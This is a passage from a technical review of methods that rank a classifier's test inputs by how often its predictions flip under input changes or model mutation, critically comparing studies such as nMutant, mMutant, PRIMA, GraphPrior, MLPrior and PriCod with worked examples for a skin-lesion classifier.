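The main measurements come from two studies by Wang and colleagues, who were trying to detect adversarial attacks. Their tool nMutant changes the input, and mMutant changes the model. Most of their results concern attacked images, which are a poor guide to ordinary errors. Several of the attacks search for the smallest change that produces a wrong prediction, so they stop just across the decision boundary, where predictions flip easily. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) attributes the instability of attacked images to the optimisation that creates them. Wang's two studies also report flip rates for images that the networks got wrong without any attack.

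For nMutant, Wang and colleagues made 1,000 changed copies of each image, using realistic changes such as different lighting or a blocked-out rectangle. They used up to 500 images per group from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The wrongly predicted images came from the training data and may be unusually difficult, since the network got them wrong even after training on them.

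Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) describe mMutant in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*. They made 500 mutants of each network by reversing the sign of the weights of a small share of its neurons. They compared 1,000 correctly classified test images with nearly all the misclassified ones (171 digits and 951 photographs).

| What changes | Images | Size of change | Flip rate, correct | Flip rate, wrong | Ratio |
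|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Digits | Step 1 | 0.13% | 3.68% | 28 |
| Input | Digits | Step 5 | 3.00% | 10.32% | 3.4 |
| Input | Digits | Step 10 | 6.31% | 14.47% | 2.3 |
| Model | Digits | 1% of neurons | 1.28% | 14.58% | 11 |
| Model | Digits | 3% of neurons | 3.06% | 27.16% | 8.9 |
| Model | Digits | 5% of neurons | 3.88% | 32.53% | 8.4 |
| Model | Photographs | 0.3% of neurons | 2.20% | 17.95% | 8.2 |
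| Model | Photographs | 0.5% of neurons | 5.05% | 32.18% | 6.4 |
| Model | Photographs | 0.7% of neurons | 7.28% | 39.76% | 5.5 |

Wrong predictions flipped more often than correct ones in every row. Changing the input separated the two less well on photographs than on digits. At the smallest step on photographs, wrong predictions flipped 42 percent of the time and correct ones up to about 24 percent, so wrong predictions flipped only roughly twice as often. The mMutant study also tried three other ways of altering the network, such as shuffling weights or replacing them with random values. Across all four methods and every size of change, wrong predictions flipped about 5 to 32 times as often as correct ones.

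The mMutant figures may exaggerate the gap somewhat. Wang and colleagues discarded inaccurate mutants by the same 90 percent rule as DeepMutation++. That rule limits how many correct predictions a mutant can flip, but not how many wrong ones. Hu and colleagues used no such filter and found a gap in the same direction, so the filter is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Larger changes reduced the ratio each time. For digits, going from step 1 to step 10 multiplied the flip rate by about 4 for wrong predictions and by nearly 50 for correct ones. A flip after a tiny change is therefore much stronger evidence of an error than a flip after a large one, but it is also much rarer, which matters if the tester can run only a few copies. At its weakest setting, switching neurons within a layer of the photograph network flipped wrong predictions 15 times as often as correct ones. But wrong predictions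 flipped in only 0.3 percent of mutants on average, or about 1.5 times per image in 500 mutants.

Overlap and pockets both predict that flips separate wrong predictions from correct ones less well as the changes get larger, so this effect does not help to decide between them. Suppose a wrong prediction is at distance 1 from a straight boundary and a correct one is at distance 3. With σ = 1, their flip probabilities are 15.9 and 0.13 percent, a ratio of about 118. With σ = 3, they are 36.9 and 15.9 percent, a ratio of only 2.3. In the pocket explanation, very large steps reach so much of the input space that the starting point hardly matters.

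Group averages can also hide a lot of overlap between individual images. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scores would give 0.5. For ordinary errors, model flip rates from sign reversal had an AUROC of 0.97 on digits and 0.92 on photographs, and input flip rates did almost the same. These values are high, but Wang and colleagues did not report the AUROC of a plain confidence score on the same errors.

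*Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) compares instability with top probability as a way to detect errors. It measures how far the class probabilities move under changes such as mirroring an image or adjusting its contrast, whether or not the predicted class flips. Wrong predictions were again less stable. The instability score detected attacks very well, but for ordinary errors it was only slightly better than top probability, with an AUROC of 0.835 against 0.834 on one collection of small photographs and 0.852 against 0.842 on ImageNet. On two classifiers given extra training against attacks, it did slightly worse than top probability. This is roughly what one would expect if most ordinary errors were near a fairly straight boundary.

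### From a flip to a chance of error

A flip rate of 17.95 percent for wrong predictions does not mean that a flipped prediction has a 17.95 percent chance of being wrong. That chance also depends on how common errors are. Assume that a network gets 10 percent of its predictions wrong, close to the 9.5 percent of the mMutant photograph network, and take the flip rates for the smallest change to that network. Out of 10,000 photographs:

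| | Flips under one random mutant | Does not flip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |
| Correct predictions | 198 | 8,802 | 9,000 |
| Total | 378 | 9,622 | 10,000 |

Of the 378 predictions that flip, 180 are wrong, or about 48 percent, compared with 10 percent of all predictions. By Bayes' rule, a flip multiplies the odds of an error by the flip rate of wrong predictions divided by that of correct ones. That ratio is 8.2 here, so the odds rise from 1:9 to about 0.9:1.

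The same mutant fails to flip about 82 percent of the wrong predictions. A prediction that does not flip still has an 8.5 percent chance of being wrong, hardly less than the original 10 percent, so although a single flip is a good reason to check a photograph, not seeing one is almost no reason to trust the prediction.

The result also depends on the error rate. If the skin classifier had these flip rates and was wrong on 5 percent of the hospital's photographs, about 299 of the 10,000 predictions would flip, and only 30 percent of those would be errors. Checking 200 of them would still find about 60 errors, compared with about 10 in a random sample of 200.

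Using more mutants helps, but flips under different mutants are not independent, because a correct prediction close to the boundary tends to flip under many of them. Two flips out of two therefore raise the chance of error to less than the 88 percent that independence would give. An average flip rate of 17.95 percent among errors could also mean either that every error flips occasionally or that a fifth of the errors flip almost always and the rest almost never. In the second case, no number of mutants would reveal the rest.

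A more recent study suggests that many errors are stable. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested models that answer questions about pictures, using small shifts, rotations, changes of scale and overlaid text. One open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered 78.7 percent of the questions in a difficult collection correctly. Its answer stayed the same under the changes on 71 percent of the questions, and 88 percent of those stable answers were correct. These figures imply that it was right on only about 56 percent of the other questions, and that about 40 percent of its errors were among the stable answers, so a search for flips would have missed them.

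In this experiment, stability correlated closely with the model's confidence (0.76), as expected if the two overlap. But not every flip looked like a small movement across a nearby boundary. In one example from Rosenfeld and colleagues, the model is asked whether a picture contains two monarch butterflies, and shifting the picture by two pixels changes the answer from "yes" to "no". The probability of the answer swings widely from one shift to the next instead of hovering around one half, so the probability from a single run would have given little warning that the answer was unstable.

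## How is the flip rate of an input measured?

To measure the input flip rate of one of the hospital's photographs, a tester follows four steps:

1. Choose a kind of change that should not alter the diagnosis, such as a shift in brightness.
2. Choose how large the changes may be.
3. Make n copies, each with a randomly drawn change, and run the skin classifier on the original and on every copy.
4. Count the copies whose predicted class differs from the original's, and divide by n.

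If 10 of 200 copies flip, the input flip rate is 5 percent.

### Choosing the changes

The change must not alter the correct answer. Enlarging a photograph, for example, can make a 5 mm lesion look like a 7 mm one. A dermatologist might reasonably change the diagnosis too, so a flip would be a sign that the classifier works. Wang and colleagues describe even nMutant's realistic changes as only "hopefully label-preserving".

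The size of the change is harder to choose, because a flip after a smaller change is stronger evidence of an error but also rarer. Wang and colleagues consider a size best if it gives the widest gap between the flip rates of wrong and correct predictions. To find that size, a tester needs labelled examples, such as the classifier's old test data.

No single noise size suits every input, either. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) studied a network that tells ships from planes. One image was 0.178 from the decision boundary and another was 2.14 away. If the boundary were flat, noise with a standard deviation of 0.178 would flip the nearer image in 16 percent of noisy copies and the farther one practically never. Noise with a standard deviation of 2.14 would flip the farther image in 16 percent of copies and the nearer one in 47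 percent.

### Changing the model instead

To measure the model flip rate, the tester runs the unchanged photograph through n slightly changed copies of the classifier. *DeepMutation* (2018) describes several ways to make these copies from a trained network. The tester can add random noise to some weights, block a neuron by setting its outgoing weights to zero, or invert a neuron by reversing the sign of its output before the activation function, which determines how strongly the neuron responds. The experiments in *DeepMutation* changed 1 percent of the weights or neurons at a time.

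The name of an operation is a poor guide to what it does. "Gaussian fuzzing" is a different operation in each of three tools:

- DeepMutation draws the new weight from a normal distribution centred on the old one.
- DeepMutation++ multiplies the old weight by 1 plus a random number, which reverses the weight's sign if that number is below −1.
- mMutant ignores the old weight and draws a new one using the mean and spread of the whole layer.

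Leaving dropout on is simpler than using mutants, because there are none to build or store. Dropout, which Aries used, randomly switches off neurons, and engineers normally apply it only during training. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) object in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* that relying on dropout restricts the tester to networks trained with it.

The tester then discards the mutants that are too inaccurate. DeepMutation++ and mMutant keep a mutant only if its accuracy is at least 90 percent of the original model's. If the skin classifier is right on 95 percent of an old test set, a mutant must be right on at least 85.5 percent. *DeepMutation* instead discards a mutant that gets wrong more than 20 percent of the inputs that the original got right. Both rules require some labelled data.

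Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) explain in *MUFF* that such a threshold is hard to set by hand, because it may reject every mutant or leave only mutants that behave just like the original. The operations also differ greatly in strength. Kim and colleagues made 20 mutants of one digit network with each operation in DeepMutation++, then measured the share of training images that some mutants got right and others got wrong. It was 0.28 percent with Gaussian fuzzing and 99.97 percent with inverted neurons. One ruined mutant is enough to push this share close to 100 percent, so the second figure does not mean that every mutant was useless. But inversion is erratic, since two mutants made by inverting neurons in the same network had accuracies 44 points apart.

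MUFF, Kim and colleagues' tool, searches for the size of the change automatically. It starts in the middle of the allowed range. It tries a smaller change if the mutants' accuracy is unstable or differs significantly from the original's, and a larger one otherwise. The search ends near the smallest change with a detectable effect. However, MUFF used 20 separately trained copies of the original network, which a hospital with one purchased classifier would not have. Like DeepCrime, it evaluates mutants by their accuracy on a whole dataset, so the size it finds may not be the best one for comparing individual photographs.

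### Sampling error and ties

The measured rate estimates the true rate, the share of all possible changed copies that would flip. If the tester draws n copies independently and the true rate is p, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The last column below gives the highest true rate that is plausible when no copy flips. At that rate, there is a 5 percent chance that none of the n copies flips.

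| Copies | Standard error at a true rate of 5% | Highest plausible rate after no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.1 points | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 0.3% |

These errors are large enough to put inputs in the wrong order. Suppose one photograph has a true flip rate of 5 percent and another has 8 percent. With 200 copies of each, the first photograph gets the higher measured rate about 9 percent of the time, and the two tie about 4 percent of the time. With 50 copies of each, the order is wrong about 20 percent of the time, and they tie about 14 percent of the time.

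Most ties are at zero, because most inputs are too far from the boundary for small changes to flip them. At nMutant's smallest step, 0.13 percent of the copies of correctly classified digits flipped. With 200 copies per image, that is an average of 0.26 flips per image, so at most about 26 in 100 of these images could flip at all, and the other 74 or more would score zero.

Drawing more copies helps little. If the boundary is flat, an input about 2.2 standard deviations of the noise away from it has a flip rate of 1.5 percent. With 200 copies, the flip rates of inputs much farther away are hard to distinguish from zero. Using 1,000 copies extends the range to only about 2.7 standard deviations. Making the noise a quarter larger would extend it as far without extra runs, but flips would then be weaker evidence of an error.

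Ties at a flip rate of zero matter if the tester can label more inputs than flip. Suppose only 150 of the hospital's 10,000 photographs flip. The last 50 of its 200 labels then go to photographs from the tied group of 9,850. If the software leaves tied photographs in file order, and the file is sorted by clinic, all 50 may come from the same clinic. Shuffling the tied photographs prevents that but is no better than random sampling within the group. Ordering them by margin is more sensible, and the tester already has the margins from running the original photographs.

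### Stopping early

A fixed number of copies wastes runs on photographs that flip almost every time. nMutant instead uses a sequential probability ratio test, which checks after each copy whether there is enough evidence to stop. The tester chooses a low flip rate p₀, typical of correct predictions, and a higher rate p₁ that would be suspicious. After n copies and c flips, the test computes:

ratio = [p₁ᶜ (1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᶜ] / [p₀ᶜ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᶜ]

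The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed results are if the true flip rate is p₁ than if it is p₀. The test flags the input when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and clears it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α). Here α is roughly the chance of flagging an input whose true rate is p₀, and β is roughly the chance of clearing one whose true rate is p₁. Wang and colleagues set both to 0.05, so the test stops when the ratio reaches 19 or falls to 1/19, about 0.053.

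Suppose the hospital chooses p₀ = 5 percent and p₁ = 15 percent. Each flip then multiplies the ratio by 0.15/0.05, or 3, and each copy that does not flip multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895. A photograph whose 2nd, 4th, 9th and 11th copies flip would give these ratios:

| Copies so far | Flips so far | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 2 | 7.20 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.62 |
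| 9 | 3 | 13.85 |
| 10 | 3 | 12.39 |
| 11 | 4 | 37.18 |

The test flags this photograph after 11 copies. It would clear a photograph that never flips after 27 copies, far fewer than 200.

The saving disappears when flips are very rare. In one of nMutant's settings for digits, p₀ is 0.17 percent and p₁ is 0.51 percent, and the formula requires 864 copies without a flip to clear an image. Wang and colleagues report an average of only 58 copies for correctly classified digits at this setting. This does not match their formula, so their efficiency figures are doubtful.

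Stopping early also makes the test better suited to flagging inputs than to ranking them, because the flip rates it produces aren't comparable. The prediction for the photograph above flipped in 4 of 11 copies, or 36 percent, but the test stopped just after a flip, which tends to inflate the rate. If another photograph were flagged after three flips in three copies, we couldn't say with confidence which of the two had the higher true rate.

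Wang and colleagues use the same test in mMutant. Stopping early saves less there because all the photographs can share one set of mutants, so the tester has to make 300 mutants if even one photograph needs that many.

### Searching for the boundary

Some methods search for the decision boundary directly and measure the input's distance from it. This distance can differ between inputs that would all score zero flips.

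*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) estimates the smallest change that flips a prediction by using gradients, the rates at which the classifier's score changes with each pixel. For a classifier with a straight boundary and score s = w·x + b, the smallest change that reaches the boundary is −s·w/‖w‖². For a neural network, DeepFool approximates the score as linear around the input, takes the step that would reach the boundary under that approximation, and recalculates from the new point. It repeats this until the predicted class changes, usually in fewer than three rounds. With several classes, it estimates the distance to each competing class in every round and steps towards the nearest.

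For example, suppose the input is a single number, x = 3, and the score is x² − 4, so the boundary is at x = 2. The score is 5 and its slope is 6, so DeepFool's first step is −5/6, which takes x to 2.167. The next two steps take it to 2.006 and then 2.00001. The steps get closer to the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool multiplies the total change by 1.02, which takes x to 1.98 and flips the class.

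The first step estimated the distance to the boundary as 0.83, when the true distance was 1. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found much larger errors in a network that classified ships and planes, where one-step estimates were too small by a factor of about 2 for the images nearest the boundary and 20 or more for some others. Following the same direction until the class changed was far more accurate, giving distances that averaged 1.06 times the shortest they could find. For 7 percent of the images, however, the line left the range of valid images before it crossed the boundary. These results come from a single network with 84 percent accuracy, but they are a good reason not to rank inputs by a one-step estimate.

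DeepFool does not guarantee the shortest distance, because it never goes back to look for a closer crossing. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary search for the closest flip point, which is the nearest input where the top two classes tie. For an input x that the model puts in class i, and another class j, they look for the point x̂ that minimises ‖x̂ − x‖ subject to:

- zᵢ(x̂) = zⱼ(x̂), so the two classes have equal probabilities;
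- zₖ(x̂) is no higher than these for any other class k.

Solving this for every other class and taking the shortest distance gives the closest flip point. The problem can have several local solutions, so no solver is certain to find the best one, but the solvers Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tried almost always agreed. The search also identifies the class on the other side of the boundary. They report that when a prediction was wrong, that class was the correct one, so it could be a useful second suggestion for a dermatologist.

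The search is much simpler if only one feature may change. *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020) gives the example of a model that recommends refusing bail to a 40-year-old but would recommend release if the same person were at least 54. Bisection can find such a threshold by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Suppose the skin classifier predicts "malignant" for a photograph at its original brightness and "benign" when the tester darkens it by 40 percent:

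| Run | Darkening | Prediction | The flip is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | malignant | 20% and 40% |
| 2 | 30% | benign | 20% and 30% |
| 3 | 25% | benign | 20% and 25% |
| 4 | 22.5% | malignant | 22.5% and 25% |

After ten runs, the interval is only 0.04 percentage points wide. But the crossing that bisection finds may not be the first one, and Yousefzadeh and O'Leary show that some lines between images cross the boundary several times. Checking a few evenly spaced points first makes the tester less likely to miss an earlier crossing. The answer also applies only to darkening.

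All these searches can produce images that no camera would. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, try to avoid this with a tool called DeepJanus. It represents each handwritten digit as a set of curves and moves their control points, so the result still looks like handwriting. DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar digits, one that the model classifies correctly and one that it misclassifies.

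DeepJanus begins with two copies of a correctly classified digit and changes one of them. It scores each copy by the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class, then multiplies the two scores. Copies scoring 0.30 and 0.10 have a product of 0.03. If another change lowers the second score to −0.05, the product becomes negative, so the copies are on opposite sides of the decision boundary. An evolutionary search repeatedly changes the pairs, giving preference to those with a small product, a short distance between the two members, and a long distance from pairs already found. This last criterion keeps the results from all coming from one part of the boundary.

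Changing the curves does not always preserve the correct answer. Riccio and Tonella asked people to identify misclassified digits from these pairs. People recognised 69 of 90 as the intended digit for a network with 99.11 percent accuracy, compared with 82 of 90 for a network with 84.34 percent accuracy. A good classifier may fail only when the digit is hard for people to read too. DeepJanus is therefore useful for judging how much distortion a model can tolerate, but it can't choose 200 photographs from the hospital's pool, because it generates new inputs and needs labelled ones to start from.

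### Cost and access

The methods need very different access to the model. The times below come from different computers, all several years old, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| Method | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Input flip rate | Predicted classes | One run per copy |
| Model flip rate | Weights, plus labelled data to check the mutants | 1.4 to 16 seconds to make a mutant, then under 1 millisecond per prediction |
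| DeepFool | Gradients | 0.05 to 1.1 seconds per image |
| Closest flip point | Class probabilities, and gradients for most solvers | Under 1 second per image, or about 5 seconds for records that mix categories and numbers |
| Bisection on one line | Predicted classes | About 12 runs |
| DeepJanus | Class probabilities, correct labels and a way to redraw inputs | About 400,000 new digits per search, or 1,200 simulated drives for a self-driving car |

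Finding flip points may take longer for ordinary image classifiers than Yousefzadeh and O'Leary reported, because they compressed each image of a digit to 100 numbers and each photograph of a ship or plane to 200.

For a small classifier, any of the methods that score existing inputs is practical. At 0.3 milliseconds per run, classifying 200 copies of each of the hospital's 10,000 photographs would take about ten minutes. Making 500 mutants at 16 seconds each would take a little over two hours, and running all the photographs through them would take another 25 minutes.

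Larger models need more computation for those runs, but many of the calculations are redundant. If a mutant differs from the original only in the ninth of ten layers, the first eight layers give the same results in both. Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization*, store those results once and run only the remaining layers of each mutant. This reduced computation by an average of 44.54 percent across 15 networks without changing any prediction. The saving is smaller when mutants change more neurons, because some of those neurons are then likely to be in early layers. It was still above 20 percent when 5 percent of the neurons changed. Two existing methods saved more, 64 and 89 percent on average, but introduced errors in the mutation score.

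## How are flips turned into an order for testing?

The simplest method is to count each photograph's flips and check the photographs with the most flips first. Counting needs no labels, but it treats every flip as equally strong evidence of an error. Suppose the prediction for one photograph flips on 20 of 100 mutants with slightly noisy weights, and the prediction for another flips on 20 of 100 mutants with some neurons blocked. If noise hardly ever flips a correct prediction but blocking often does, the first photograph is more suspicious, but counting ranks the two equally.

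A tester with some labelled examples can train a second model, called a ranker, to weight each kind of flip. Most of the methods below do this. Their rankers usually use other information as well, so it is often hard to tell how much of their success comes from flips.

### How PRIMA scores one photograph

PRIMA, published in 2021, is the method that later ones in this line build on or set themselves apart from. It changes both the model and the input. Four rules change the model:

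- add random noise to some of the weights;
- shuffle some of the weights;
- block some neurons;
- invert some neurons.

Five more rules change some of an image's pixels by adding noise, shuffling them, turning them white, turning them black or reversing their colours. PRIMA has separate rules for text, which alter small parts of it, and for tabular records, which alter individual values.

To score one of the hospital's photographs, PRIMA makes 200 altered copies with each of the five image rules and runs all 1,000 through the skin classifier. It then runs the unchanged photograph through 100 mutants from each of the four model rules, for another 400 predictions. The total is 1,400 extra predictions per photograph, or 14 million for the pool of 10,000.

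PRIMA then condenses those predictions into a short list of features, the numbers that the ranker will use. Some features are flip counts, such as the number of blocked-neuron mutants that change the predicted class. Others are probability shifts, which measure how far the class probabilities move, even if the predicted class stays the same. Suppose the original classifier gives a photograph the probabilities (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and a mutant gives it (0.55, 0.40, 0.05). The prediction hasn't flipped, so this mutant adds nothing to the flip count, but the margin between the top two classes has fallen from 0.50 to 0.15. Probability shifts can therefore distinguish between photographs that all have zero flips.

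The ranker is XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees one after another, each fitted to the earlier trees' errors. It learns from a validation set of labelled photographs held back from the classifier's training. Every validation photograph goes through the same 1,400 predictions, and the tester marks it 1 if the classifier got it wrong and 0 if not. The trained ranker then scores each unlabelled photograph, and the dermatologists start with the highest-scoring ones.

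A validation set of 1,000 labelled photographs would need five times as many labels as the hospital's whole budget allows, and at an error rate of 5 percent it would contain only about 50 failures for the ranker to learn from. PRIMA makes more sense for someone who already has those labels, such as the company that trained the classifier.

### What PRIMA achieved

PRIMA's developers tested it on 36 pairs of dataset and model. On the classifiers, its mean RAUC-100 was 0.888, compared with 0.751 for DeepGini. If a pool has at least 100 failures and they are spread evenly through the top of the list, those scores mean about 89 failures in the first 100 inputs for PRIMA and about 75 for DeepGini. A random order would score close to the pool's failure rate.

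The largest difference came from models trained on polluted labels, which were partly wrong. PRIMA scored 1.000 there, meaning practically all of its first 100 inputs were failures, while DeepGini scored 0.561. This case favours a ranker with labels, because a network trained on wrong answers can repeat them with high confidence. A confidence score misses such failures, but a ranker trained on labelled examples of them can learn to recognise more.

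PRIMA took about 10 minutes and DeepGini about 0.1 minutes. The extra time is worth it to find 14 more failures in the first 100 labels, at least if a dermatologist is doing the labelling, so the running time is a weaker objection to PRIMA than the validation set.

PRIMA's results were less impressive in a trial at a large car maker, which covered four models that recognise road scenes for self-driving vehicles. At larger budgets, PRIMA nearly tied with its rivals in some cases and did slightly worse in others. Its developers present the trial as confirmation that the method is practical. They include the weaker results in a table but don't discuss them in the text. PRIMA's advantage seems to be mostly at the front of the list, where a tester with few labels needs it.

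The developers also listed the ten features that contributed most to the ranking. The flip counts on the list all came from changing the model, while changes to the input appeared only as probability shifts. So PRIMA gives some support to the model flip rate and hardly any to the input flip rate, even though five of its nine rules for images, and 1,000 of its 1,400 predictions, change the input. One possible reason is that most images tie at zero input flips, while their probabilities still move a little. Such lists are only a rough guide, though, because when two features carry much the same information, a ranker may rely on one and barely use the other, so a feature can rank low and still be useful.

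PRIMA learned from labelled failures and DeepGini did not, so PRIMA's lead over DeepGini can't be attributed to flips alone. A fairer comparison would give the same labels to a ranker that uses only the class probabilities from one run. That ranker might learn that "benign" at 80 percent is wrong more often than "malignant" at 80 percent. Fixed formulas such as DeepGini or the margin can't express that difference.

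### A flip count without labels

A plain flip count is a cleaner test because it uses no labels. In *GraphPrior*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared a plain flip count with several confidence scores and with rankers that used the same flips.

GraphPrior is for graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items. Such a network might assign a scientific paper to a topic using both its text and the papers it cites. Dang and colleagues tested four types of network on each of four datasets, making 16 combinations. Three of the datasets are collections of linked papers (CiteSeer, Cora and PubMed). The fourth contains users of the music site LastFM, and the task is to predict each user's home country.

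GraphPrior makes its mutants by training 80 to 240 new networks with slightly different settings, such as the number of training rounds or the width of the hidden layers, rather than by altering copies of the trained network. It then counts how many mutants disagree with the original network about each item. The learned version instead gives a ranker a list of 0s and 1s for each item, with one digit per mutant showing whether it disagrees, so that some mutants can count for more than others. The best ranker was a random forest, which combines many decision trees grown on random parts of the data.

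The table gives APFD averaged over the four network types. Random order scores about 0.5.

| Collection | DeepGini | Top probability | Flip count | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 0.658 | 0.686 | 0.715 | 0.694 |
| Cora | 0.715 | 0.757 | 0.807 | 0.803 |
| PubMed | 0.633 | 0.675 | 0.738 | 0.766 |
| LastFM | 0.700 | 0.739 | 0.734 | 0.803 |
| All | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.748 | 0.766 |

The flip count beat every confidence score in 14 of the 16 combinations, and both losses were on LastFM. Margin did about as well as top probability overall, at 0.712. DeepGini was clearly weaker than either, so beating DeepGini alone may be weak evidence that a method works well.

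Ordering by flip count did best at the front of the list. The first 10 percent of items contained 35 percent of the failures, compared with about 26 percent when ordered by top probability. By 60 percent of the items, flip count had fallen slightly behind, with 87 percent of the failures against about 88. Ties among items that flip on few mutants or none would explain why it fell behind.

The ranker did much better than the count on LastFM, where the count had done badly, and somewhat better on PubMed. It did about the same on Cora and worse on CiteSeer. LastFM and PubMed are the larger collections, with 7,624 and 19,717 items, while the other two have about 3,000 each. So the ranker may have had too few failures to learn from on the small ones, although four collections are not enough to be sure.

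Unlike PRIMA, GraphPrior gets its ranker's labels from the errors the network makes on its own training data, so the tester doesn't need a separate validation set. But a network makes fewer errors on examples it has already seen, and those errors may not resemble the ones it makes on new examples.

The main doubt about GraphPrior is whether its mutants are small changes. One of the settings it changes only controls whether the software caches intermediate results, which shouldn't alter what the network computes. Mutants that differ from the original in no other way would disagree with it only because training is random. The flip count is therefore close to a vote among independently trained networks. Dang and colleagues compared that vote with the confidence of a single network, but not with the average confidence of all the networks they had trained, which would have been the natural baseline.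 Their result is good evidence that disagreement between models helps to find failures, but weaker evidence that small mutations do.

Training the mutants took about 35 minutes, while computing each confidence score took less than a second. These networks are small, and retraining a large one 80 times would be impractical for most testers.

The lead also shrank on manipulated data. Dang and colleagues attacked 30 percent of the test items, using eight attacks that add or remove links to mislead the network. The flip count averaged 0.718 and top probability 0.711, practically a tie, while the random forest kept a small lead at 0.732. The study reports 604 test subjects, but that total counts the 16 ordinary combinations four times, and most of the rest are attacked versions of them.

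### MLPrior and the weight of the other features

*Test Input Prioritization for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to tabular data and older kinds of classifier. Its method, MLPrior, makes 100 mutants of the classifier by slightly changing its settings. For example, it moves some of the thresholds at which a decision tree branches, or changes the number of neighbours a nearest-neighbour classifier uses. It also makes 20 copies of each record, setting one randomly chosen attribute to 0 in each copy.

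Setting an attribute to 0 is often a large change. If a patient's age becomes 0, the correct answer might well change too. But setting an attribute to 0 has no effect on records where it is already 0. If the software stores "male" as 0 and "female" as 1, for example, zeroing that attribute changes only the women's records.

MLPrior gives an XGBoost ranker the flips from the 100 mutants, the flips from the 20 copies and the record's original attributes. It includes the attributes to show where the record lies relative to the decision boundary. As in GraphPrior, the ranker learns from the classifier's training data.

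MLPrior was tested on 185 subjects according to the abstract and 305 according to the description of the study, but only 25 of them pair a classifier with an unaltered dataset. MLPrior beat every confidence score on all 25. On the 15 pairs with two classes, its APFD averaged 0.854, compared with 0.719 for every confidence score. On the ten pairs with more classes, it averaged 0.812, compared with 0.731 for DeepGini. The whole process takes less than 20 seconds because MLPrior doesn't retrain the classifier.

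These are larger gains than GraphPrior's, but there are good reasons to think that flips account for only part of them. Averaging the results by type of classifier gives:

| Classifier under test | DeepGini | MLPrior | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.638 | 0.797 | 0.159 |
| Logistic regression | 0.716 | 0.847 | 0.130 |
| Decision tree | 0.752 | 0.866 | 0.114 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.110 |
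| XGBoost | 0.797 | 0.852 | 0.055 |

Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats each attribute as independent evidence. MLPrior mutates it only by moving the probability threshold at which it switches from one class to the other. If the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.4, the records that flip are exactly those with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. These flips depend only on the probability, so they contain no information that a confidence score lacks. Naive Bayes still shows the largest gain in the table, so that gain must come from the zeroed copies, the original attributes or what the ranker learned from labels.

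MLPrior mutates XGBoost in the same way, and its gain is smallest there. The ranker is itself an XGBoost model that takes all the attributes as input. When the classifier under test is simple, the ranker can learn patterns that the classifier cannot represent, and so predict its errors. When the classifier is already XGBoost, this advantage is smaller. MLPrior may thus work partly by using a stronger model to predict a weaker one's errors, which is sensible but has little to do with decision boundaries.

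The logistic regression result supports the same conclusion. Logistic regression has a straight boundary, so flips should add little information beyond the margin. MLPrior's changes are not evenly spread noise, so they might add some, but a gain of 0.130 is far more than one would expect from flips alone.

### Comparing a model with the one it was made from

Engineers often make one model from another. They can then compare the two models instead of building mutants, as PriCod and MetaSel do.

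PriCod orders test inputs for compressed models. To make a network small enough to run on a phone, engineers store each weight with fewer bits, typically 8 instead of 32. Eight bits allow 256 different values, so if the weights lie between −1 and 1, the values are about 0.008 apart and rounding moves a weight by at most about 0.004. The compressed network is in effect a mutant of the original, but one that people will use and whose failures they want to find.

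A single comparison gives each input one flip or none, so nearly all inputs would tie if they were ranked by flips. *PriCod* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the difference between the two models' outputs in 17 ways. One is the Manhattan distance, the sum of the sizes of the changes in the probabilities. If compression moved a photograph's probabilities from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.55, 0.40, 0.05), the distance would be 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.40, although the predicted class stays the same. A ranker combines these measures with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input's content. The embedding plays the same role as the attributes in MLPrior.

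Across 182 subjects, PriCod beat the other methods by an average of 7.43 to 55.89 percent on ordinary inputs, and by similar amounts on noisy and attacked ones. Random order was one of the methods compared and presumably accounts for the upper figure, so the lower figure is more informative. Li and colleagues stress that PriCod does not use mutation testing, and say PRIMA can't handle compressed models because it needs internal information that those models don't make available.

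Comparing a model with its original has an advantage over comparing it with a random mutant. The original is usually a little more accurate than the compressed version, and a short calculation shows why that matters. Suppose the model under test has error rate e, the reference model has error rate r, and the two disagree on a share d of the inputs. With two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. Let b be the share of all inputs on which they disagree and the tested model is wrong, and c the share on which they disagree and it is right. Then b + c = d. Also b − c = e − r, because on all other inputs the two models are right or wrong together. Solving for b gives:

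share of disagreements on which the tested model is wrong = b/d = 1/2 + (e − r)/(2d)

This is always below one half if the reference is less accurate than the tested model, and always above if it is more accurate. The table applies the formula to a skin classifier that is wrong on 10 percent of photographs, with invented but plausible figures for the references.

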